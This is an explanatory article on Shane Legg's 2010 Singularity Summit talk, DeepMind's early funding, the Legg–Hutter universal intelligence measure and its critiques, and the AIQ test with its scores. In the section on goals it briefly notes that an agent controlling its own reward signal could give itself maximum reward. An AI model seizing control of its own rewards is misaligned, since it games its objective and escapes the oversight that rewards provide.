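# Shane Legg's 2010 Singularity Summit talk on measuring machine intelligence

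## What did Shane Legg say at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and in what setting?

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand and one of the three founders of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In August 2010, a few weeks before the company was incorporated, he gave a talk called "Universal measures of intelligence" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Engineers could track how fast computers were improving, but the field had no agreed way to track how intelligent machines were becoming. To address this gap, Legg presented a mathematical definition of intelligence he had developed with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and first results from the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that applies the definition.

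### The summit and the speaker

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosted the summit at the Hyatt Regency hotel on 14 and 15 August 2010. The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1993 paper for the moment when people bring about an intelligence greater than their own. Vinge expected a feedback loop to follow, with greater intelligence producing better technology, which would raise intelligence further. In their press release, the organisers promised an audience of hundreds of AI researchers, philosophers, entrepreneurs and interested laypeople (*Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco*, 2010).

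Legg's subject was somewhat outside that year's theme. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, announced a shift towards neuroscience, bioscience and the enhancement of human intelligence, which he called the other route to the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was to speak on reverse-engineering the brain, and Irene Pepperberg, known for her research on parrots, on the ethics of enhancing non-human intelligence. The press release lists neither Legg nor his future business partner Demis Hassabis among the speakers. Hutter had already presented the theory behind Legg's talk at the previous summit, in a talk called "Foundations of Intelligent Agents". A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Hutter spent the first ten minutes on Ockham's razor, induction and Turing machines.

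Legg trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, before he returned to university in 2003. According to a biography that estropico (2009) posted with the notice for a London event, he received his doctorate from the University of Lugano in 2008 with a thesis called "Machine super intelligence". The thesis work won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, so the summit's hosts already knew of him when he spoke there. By 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London.

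*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) recounts a talk Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. The advance notice lists much of what he later covered in San Francisco: what intelligence is, how to formalise it, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI and a computable approximation of it. The notice doesn't mention a test, and the AIQ was the new part of the 2010 talk.

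### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Legg and Hassabis both wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Few researchers would admit to that aim at the time, when existing programs could each do only one kind of task, such as translating or playing chess. Hassabis, a chess prodigy and former game designer, had taken up neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. He also spoke at the summit, and *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, describes him as a nervous 34-year-old who stalled before he could bring himself to say "AGI".

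Hassabis's talk was about how to build such a machine. He thought symbolic AI, in which researchers write out the rules of thought by hand, had failed to deliver. In his view, copying the brain's physical networks was a task on the scale of mapping every star, and it also meant studying the brain at the wrong level, like opening up a computer to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to draw general lessons from them. A corner of his first slide showed a blue swirl with the name DeepMind underneath, which Hodson writes was the first public reference to the company.

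The lecture was also a way to meet Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the conference. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation in the hope of a minute with him, and they met at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. According to *Ego, fear and money*, the New York Times account by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, introduced the two. *Book Review*, a blog post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. The two accounts are compatible. If the second is right, DeepMind owed its first large investor partly to Legg's connections with the people who ran the event.

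Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and had prepared an opening about it. He remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value. *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding from Peter Thiel* (Business Insider, 2023) reports that Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to Hodson. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States. The unfashionable goal seems to have helped, since *Book review*, another post on Mallaby's biography, attributes Thiel's willingness partly to the contrarian nature of the bet.

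Hodson writes that Hassabis "officially founded" DeepMind on 15 November 2010, but Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 and was called Friars 2022 Limited until 15 November, when it took the name DeepMind. The placeholder name suggests that the founders acquired a ready-made company, a common practice in Britain. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* is consistent with this. It shows that on 8 December 2010 the company notified the register that a director named Tom Pickthorn had left, that Hassabis had become a director and that Suleyman had become company secretary.

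The first share issues after that were on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. Companies House received notice of Legg's and Suleyman's appointments as directors on 27 January 2012, more than a year after the company had begun work. When Legg and Hassabis spoke in San Francisco in August 2010, DeepMind had a logo and a plan but did not yet legally exist, whichever of the possible founding dates is correct.

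### The talk

The organisers put recordings of a dozen sessions online, including Legg's. The forum post *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* also lists a panel on "Narrow and General Intelligence" with Legg, Yudkowsky, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. The outline of Legg's own talk comes from its published abstract and audience members' notes.

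Legg began by complaining that nobody could graph the progress of machine intelligence over time, because there was no unit for measuring it. Kurzweil had made graphs of computing power by year famous, but computing power is a poor substitute for intelligence, since a faster computer may only run a bad program faster. Without a graph of intelligence itself, people who think AI is advancing rapidly and people who think it has stalled have little to argue with except impressions.

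A unit requires a decision about what to measure, and here Legg used a grid with two distinctions. One can take human intelligence as the standard, or some ideal of intelligence that humans themselves may fall short of. One can also look at a system's internal workings, or only at its external behaviour. Together these give four views:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Does the system think by the same processes as a person? | Does it behave like a person? |
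| **Ideal** | Does it reason as a perfect reasoner would? | Does it act as successfully as possible? |

Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, belongs under "human, external". Hassabis's programme of learning from the brain leans towards "human, internal", at least as a source of ideas, while Legg chose "ideal, external".

Legg and Hutter (2007) had already made the case for an ideal standard in *Universal Intelligence*, the paper behind the talk. They observe that the lack of a definition of intelligence is most problematic for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans. Such a system might be very capable without resembling a person, so resemblance is a poor measure of its intelligence. Resemblance also has a ceiling, because it cannot go beyond full human likeness, and a curve meant to run for decades should not stop there. An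 external measure, based on behaviour, applies equally to a hand-written program, a copy of the brain's networks and whatever Hassabis's middle way might produce, so researchers can compare rival designs without first settling which is right.

Legg then gave the definition in words. He and Hutter had built on existing definitions, looking for the features that expert definitions had in common. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 informal definitions. Their own one-sentence version predates both 2007 papers. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defines intelligence as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

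The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A dog learning to fetch is a fair analogy. The dog is the agent, the system being judged. The garden, the ball and the owner make up the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on and receives information from. The dog sees the ball land, runs or sits, and sometimes gets a biscuit, which is the reward. In the formal version, the reward is a number, perhaps 1 for a biscuit and 0 for none. At each step the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. Nobody can explain the rules of fetch to a dog, so it has to discover which actions lead to biscuits, just as a reinforcement learning program has to discover which actions lead to rewards.

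In the definition, "an agent" can be anything that takes in observations and acts, so it doesn't need a body, a language or a brain. "Achieve goals" makes success the criterion. The goal is contained in the rewards, so a tester can set any agent any goal by deciding what to reward, and can then score the agent by how much reward it collects. A dog that prefers digging to biscuits will score badly when biscuits are the reward, even if it digs skilfully.

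The last phrase, "a wide range of environments", separates intelligence from specialised skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed superbly in one environment but could do nothing in any other. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence means coping with many possible situations, not just a few specific ones. The definition doesn't mention learning but requires it, because an agent that might face any of a great many environments can't start with the right behaviour for each and has to work out which one it is in. The definition also makes intelligence a matter of degree. The amount of reward an agent collects can rise a little every year and be plotted on a graph, whereas Turing's test yields only a pass or a fail.

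Legg then presented a formula that turns the sentence into a single number, which he and Hutter call universal intelligence. The number is the agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. He did not give the full mathematics, including the exact set of environments, and said a proper account would take a fifty-page paper.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, so Legg spent the last part of the talk on how to estimate it. His test runs an agent in a large sample of environments and averages the results. He told the audience that he had done a good deal of the work in the previous week. He had tested MC-AIXI, a program that approximates Hutter's ideal agent by random sampling, in more than a thousand environments.

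Legg gave two reasons for some confidence in the sample. Scores were much the same whichever subset of the environments he used, and a person who tried a small part of the test found some environments simple, some tough, and a few incomprehensible. The similar scores are useful evidence that a score does not depend much on which environments are sampled. They have less bearing on whether the environments resemble problems that anyone cares about, because all the subsets came from the same source and could share the same bias. The human trial suggests a good spread of difficulty, but it involved only one person and a handful of environments.

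Legg ended by asking whether it would soon be possible to measure progress in machine intelligence. With a working test, researchers could score each year's best program and draw the graph he had complained was missing at the start of his talk. Testing people on the same scale would show how far machines still had to go, although Legg indicated that a person would need a long time to complete the test. The attendees' notes don't record when he expected machine scores to reach human ones. He had been more forthcoming at Birkbeck the previous autumn, where Wood reports that his final slide was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

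## How does the formula for universal intelligence work, and does it capture intelligence?

In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter write the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the environment's complexity in bits. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1.

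### Building the formula

V averages over chance events from either the agent or the environment. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

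When rewards are added up over time, which agent scores higher can depend on how long they are counted. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it has fallen behind. Reinforcement learning usually handles this by discounting the future, so that each step's reward is given a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight. With a fraction of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever fraction is chosen, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to include an adjustable setting. They admitted only environments whose total reward is at most 1, however long they run, so the balance between early and late rewards is part of each environment.

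An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Such an environment can still be random, since a short program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter argue that the restriction is minor, because no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense and a computer can't be used to test an agent in an environment it can't simulate.

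There are infinitely many computable environments, which rules out a plain average. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would give every agent a score of zero, so some environments have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, using the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Testers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

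Applying Occam's razor can still end badly. In another of the paper's examples, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, and the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward sensible expectations on average, even if those expectations lead to disaster in some environments.

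They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a given reference machine. The reference machine is a universal computer or, equivalently, a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of that length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

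Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. The weight 2^(−K) is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. The weights sum to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

An environment's complexity differs from its difficulty. For example, an environment may behave in intricate ways yet give full reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to models of the environment, and a good model may be far more complex than a good strategy.

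### From a chess specialist to AIXI

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented example with only three environments, two easy ones called A and B, and chess. A simple learner does fairly well in A and B, while a specialist plays perfect chess and can do nothing else.

| Environment | Cost in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0 |
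| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 20 | 0.00000095 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 0.4 = 0.0875. The specialist scores about 0.000001.

Legg and Hutter expect real programs to rank in the same way. They expect an agent that acts randomly to score lowest, apart from agents that try to fail, and Deep Blue to score very low as well. A basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pairing of observation and action, and nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record.

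This learner misses some very simple patterns. If the environment rewards alternating between two actions, the agent has to remember its last action, so a version that remembers two steps does better. That version has trouble with an environment that works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Sliding down earns several times as much as resting for both turns, so an agent that plans two steps ahead will climb.

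The paper argues for this ranking without calculating any scores, and the argument has a gap. A larger table takes longer to fill, so an agent with a longer memory could get less reward in the simplest environments, which count most.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible Υ. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, using the weights in the formula as initial probabilities. After each observation it updates these probabilities, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI, so AIXI comes first by construction, and its rank is not independent evidence that the measure is right.

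Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, but say it is hard to know without experiments.

### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, and so does every score. Suppose that on a second machine A takes 4 bits, B takes 6 and chess takes only 1, as if chess were a built-in command. Although neither agent has changed, the learner now scores about 0.044 and the specialist, which scored almost nothing on the first machine, scores 0.5.

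Hibbard (2009) raised this problem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, over a year before Legg's talk, and concluded that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. In the extended version of the paper, Hibbard proves that for any environment there is a universal machine on which an agent's score is half its reward in that environment, plus an arbitrarily small remainder.

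On the rigged machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Every other program needs a row of zeros in front of it, and twenty zeros cut the weight of every other environment by a factor of about a million. The machine can still run every program, so it is still a universal computer.

The most damaging result comes from a paper Hutter himself co-wrote, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It uses a slightly larger class of environments and discounted rewards. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and any margin ε > 0, some universal weighting puts the agent within ε of the highest possible score. They also prove that for an AIXI built with one weighting, there is another under which it scores at most ε while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

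Part of the proof uses a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. If the prior gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that never departs from the policy can't tell this environment from the normal one. In a task that rewards predicting bits, AIXI could keep getting one in three right when random guessing would get half.

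Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. Their first defence was a theorem about K. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running an interpreter, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a long string, but K is an exponent in Υ, so a fixed difference in bits multiplies an environment's weight by a fixed factor. Chess takes 19 fewer bits to describe on the second machine, which multiplies its weight by 524,288.

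The theorem is more useful for prediction than for action. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can recover from a bad start, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Changing the machine alters a predictor's total number of errors only by a constant, but even for prediction the constants can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a guarantee on a trained predictor's average performance carries over from one machine to another, but with constants that grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

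A second defence is to insist on a natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the machine itself. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and thought the ranking of their simple agents didn't depend much on it either. They offered no proof, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

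Another option is to require short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Someone then has to choose the standard, and the rule may not exclude the bad cases. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε at one in a thousand, a dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one. Picking a small, plain language in advance does protect against gross distortions, because a researcher who does so is unlikely to hit on a dogmatic machine by accident. It gives much less reason to trust the ranking of agents with similar scores.

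*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) treats the dependence on the choice of machine as a possible advantage, since a machine on which chess is easy to program could be used to measure chess intelligence. The paper also proposes a symmetry condition for measures that allow negative rewards, under which an agent that behaves the same whatever rewards it receives scores exactly zero. An agent that does nothing would therefore score zero, as would a chess program that plays to win even when the environment punishes winning. A program that learned chess from its rewards could still score higher on a machine that favours chess.

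Agents can also practise before the test. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor or agent on it. They also say a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

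Practice favours flexible agents. On the second machine, a capable learner could learn chess and catch up with the specialist. But practice doesn't change the weights in the score, and it helps only agents that explore. Leike and Hutter point out that adding exploration can free an agent from its initial bias, but the agent then has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

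### Incomputability and the case for simplicity

No program can calculate K for every object, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition, unlike a test, doesn't have to be computable. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The reply is fair, but the definition's practical value then depends on how well Υ can be approximated.

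Incomputability also causes a theoretical problem. AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so it can't model a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict.

A common substitute for K is Levin complexity, Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and is computable. José Hernández-Orallo used it in the 1990s for the C-test, a set of letter sequences to complete. His *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) replaces the C-test's minimal reference machine with a language model. The programs are prompts in ordinary language, and a prompt takes more bits the less probable its wording is to the model. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on such a machine, whereas a program for a minimal universal computer would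 have to contain the whole list. Using a reference model with 14 billion parameters, Hernández-Orallo tested twelve language models and found that their success fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

This makes the test practical and settles the choice of machine by building human culture into it. But the test is then not neutral, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not favour any culture or species. The test also consists of continuing sequences. They had criticised the original C-test for this because success in the real world requires acting as well as predicting.

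Another objection is based on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite environments. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, which they don't in their measure. Hibbard supports this answer with a proof that every agent gets the same score in a finite version of the measure, if environments of the same size have equal weight and no environment ever returns to an earlier state. The formula can therefore give agents different scores only because its weights favour some environments over others.

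This relies heavily on Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious basis for thinking simpler environments are more likely. They note that simple and complex things coexist, such as elementary particles and the planets they make up.

The criticism that the razor is vague is weaker against Legg and Hutter than against most who use it, because K is exact once the machine is fixed. The criticism that the razor lacks a foundation is harder to answer. Hibbard observes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. This justifies small weights for extremely complex environments, but it doesn't justify halving the weight with each added bit, or how the weights rank the fairly simple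 environments that determine most of the score. Hibbard also notes that environments serve as questions in this measure, and that environments with longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions adding scores from different environments. A weighted sum assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. The toy example combines 0.6 in environment A with 1 in chess, although nothing outside the formula determines how much one is worth relative to the other. Someone who thinks there are several separate kinds of intelligence would want a profile of scores instead of a total.

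### Look-up tables, understanding and goals

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It behaves intelligently, but few people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that their definition would count such a machine as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, because they don't care how an agent succeeds. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

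Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table, similar to Block's machine, can score as close to AIXI as one likes. The table stores AIXI's actions for enough initial steps and then repeats any fixed action. It would be far too large to build, so the example does not undermine the measure's use in engineering. But it shows that Υ measures what an agent achieves, so anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how an agent reaches its answers needs a different measure.

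Legg and Hutter treat John Searle's Chinese room in the same way. Searle described a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and concluded that a system can seem to understand without understanding. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part. If it makes no measurable difference, they consider it irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same of consciousness and emotion. Their position is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks understanding is part of the meaning of "intelligence".

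A more practical concern is that the measure uses reward as its only goal, so capable agents that pursue something else score lower, like the dog that prefers digging to biscuits. Legg and Hutter argue that the measure needs some goal, since the intelligence of an agent without one would be unobservable. They admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and issue the reward. An agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

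*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. Outputs score highly when they are correct in their context. This would be fairer to an agent that is indifferent to the tester's rewards, though someone still has to decide what counts as correct.

Legg and Hutter now make more modest use of their own measure in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which describes that use as "not literal". The paper draws on the measure for the idea of a continuum of intelligence that runs from present systems past human level towards AIXI. For readers who find all computable tasks too broad a standard, it suggests limiting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, but adds that a strict limit of this kind would invalidate many of the theory's optimality guarantees for AIXI.

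## Can the definition be turned into a working test?

The AIQ estimates universal intelligence from a random sample of environments. Legg published it the year after the summit with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta, lead author of the MC-AIXI papers. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), they put practicality ahead of theoretical purity and replace the parts of the formula that no computer can compute.

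### How the test works

Each environment is a random program in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program works on a tape, a row of cells that each hold a number. Two symbols move a pointer left or right along the tape, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, one reads input and one writes output. The last two are brackets around a loop, which repeats until the number under the pointer is zero. With unlimited memory, BF can compute anything that any computer can. BF also suits random sampling, because random strings of its symbols make valid programs.

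The test has five steps:

1. Draw symbols at random until the one that marks the end of a program comes up.
2. Delete code that does nothing, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard the program unless it both reads input and writes output.
3. Run the program, and discard it if it ever needs more than 1,000 computation steps to respond.
4. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first number it writes is the reward, which the test scales to between −100 and +100, and the second is the observation.
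5. Repeat with thousands of programs and average the results.

Step 3 has a limit because some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The test treats a program that would run forever the same as one that is too slow. About 90% of programs respond in time. Legg and Veness also added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

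The formula multiplies the reward from each environment by 2^(−K). The test omits this weight because drawing programs at random already applies it. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a particular 3-bit program comes up on average once in 8 draws and a particular 5-bit program once in 32. In the earlier example with three environments, 3,200 draws would produce A about 400 times, B about 100 times and chess almost certainly never. A plain average over the draws therefore counts A four times as heavily as B, as the formula does. Multiplying by the weight as well would count simplicity twice.

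Sampling also avoids the need to calculate K. Hernández-Orallo's C-test does grade its questions by complexity, and Legg and Veness note that grading a single 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. But with sampling, they know only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is. An environment that many programs produce also gets some extra weight, although the shortest program still contributes the most.

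One more random bit decides whether the test reverses the sign of all of a program's rewards. An agent that acts at random behaves the same either way, so it loses from the reversed version what it gains on average from the original, and it scores zero. The same is true of any agent that ignores its rewards, so the test meets the symmetry condition described in the previous section. The reversal also cancels out rewards that don't depend on the agent's actions. For example, a program that would give +100 for any action gives −100 half the time instead.

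Universal intelligence admits only environments whose total reward is at most 1, and nobody can check whether an arbitrary program meets this limit. Legg and Veness instead limit each reward and stop each run after a fixed number of cycles. They decided against discounting because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has learned the most. But the tester now has to choose the length of a run, which is the kind of adjustable setting that Legg and Hutter had kept out of the definition.

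Averages over random programs are noisy, so Legg and Veness sort the programs into groups by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain. They run more programs from the groups where scores vary most and correct for this in the average, which made the test about four times as efficient. They also run every program with both signs, and recommend comparing two agents on the same programs so that neither gets an easier sample.

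### The scores

Notes from the summit audience record Legg's first results:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with function approximation | Estimates the long-run value of each action with a formula that carries over to similar situations | 477 |
| Q(λ) | Keeps a table of these values and shares credit for a reward among the actions that led up to it | 405 |
| Q(0) | Keeps the same table but updates only the latest action | 303 |
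| Frequency counter | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, whatever it observes | 277 |
| Random | Picks any action | 0 |

These figures can't be compared with those in the 2011 paper, which uses a different scale. The frequency counter's score was 91% of Q(0)'s, even though the counter can't respond to anything it observes. This suggests that in many of the environments an agent could do nearly as well by finding one good action and repeating it.

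The 2011 experiments include two agents not in the table. HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate (how far each new reward shifts its estimates). MC-AIXI learns a model of the environment from recent events and plans by simulating random futures. In the main experiment, each cell of the tape could hold one of five symbols. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time, ran on 10,000 sampled programs per test. Legg and Veness tuned each agent's settings for the best score.

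In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the authors expected. From lowest to highest score, they were the random agent, the frequency counter, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Scores fell in shorter runs because the agents had less time to learn, but all except MC-AIXI kept the same order. MC-AIXI learns a more complex model, which takes longer, and the authors' first attempts to make it score as well in short runs failed.

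MC-AIXI also allowed a different kind of check, since its designers can make it stronger or weaker without changing its basic method. In runs of 50,000 cycles, its score rose consistently as it simulated more futures before each action. Letting its model use a longer stretch of recent history raised the score up to a depth of 8 and then seemed to stop helping, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suggest that the extra history may help only in longer runs.

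They then varied the machine by trying tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, giving the observations more cells, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the limit on computation. All the agents learned more slowly with larger tapes and observations, but the results were otherwise much the same.

### How far to trust them

Legg and Veness concede that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. Their main evidence is that agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. That expectation is reasonable for the simpler agents, because each adds an ability to the one below it. MC-AIXI's first place is more questionable, and after the talk one attendee wondered whether the environments were biased towards what it does well. Veness and Hutter had helped design MC-AIXI, and Hutter and Legg had designed HLQ(λ), so the two highest-scoring agents came from the people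 behind the test and its theory. But a test rigged for MC-AIXI would be unlikely to show its weakness in short runs. The two checks Legg presented at the summit, the agreement between subsets and the human trial, don't settle whether the test is biased towards MC-AIXI.

The choice of BF is a larger uncertainty. Legg and Veness tried no other language, and they take some comfort from the fact that BF gave sensible results without their having to search for a machine that did. This is a fair reply to the worry about freak machines like those Leike and Hutter later constructed. But all of Legg and Veness's variations were still versions of BF. They expect a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, to favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling the logic language Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules. A very simple machine like BF favours small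 abstract puzzles, much like those in IQ tests. They think the best complex machine would resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but it would be much harder to build.

Ondřej Vadinský, a computer scientist at the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiments and reported the results in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). His results were close to the originals for the frequency counter and the three Q-learning agents, but differed for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, he found that changing the number of available actions had some effect. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, and he suggests that the environments may not be complex enough.

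Later results are consistent with that suspicion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) ran the AIQ on two agents that use deep learning, or learning with many-layered neural networks. With enough training, their highest scores were comparable to those of classical Q-learning, a method from 1989. Deep learning has mastered tasks far beyond the older method, so the AIQ probably lacks tasks that need the extra power. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) evaluated deep Q-learning, which DeepMind had used a decade earlier to learn Atari games. Researchers therefore still use the AIQ to compare learning algorithms, but not to produce the yearly graph of the best AI that Legg had in mind.

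### Rival tests and a trial with people

*An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) surveys the field and concludes that the AIQ is the best practical candidate for a general test, despite its limits. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues developed the AIQ's main rivals, including the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g because two series alternate. To reduce the influence of the reference machine, Hernández-Orallo used only series with no alternative explanation of similar complexity.

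Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) report in *Measuring universal intelligence* that people's C-test scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test, a kind of support that the AIQ lacks. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do well on typical IQ questions. A person who is good at letter series is usually good at other things, but a program needn't be, so a test that works for people can fail for machines. Legg and Veness, like Legg and Hutter earlier, also fault the C-test for not being interactive.

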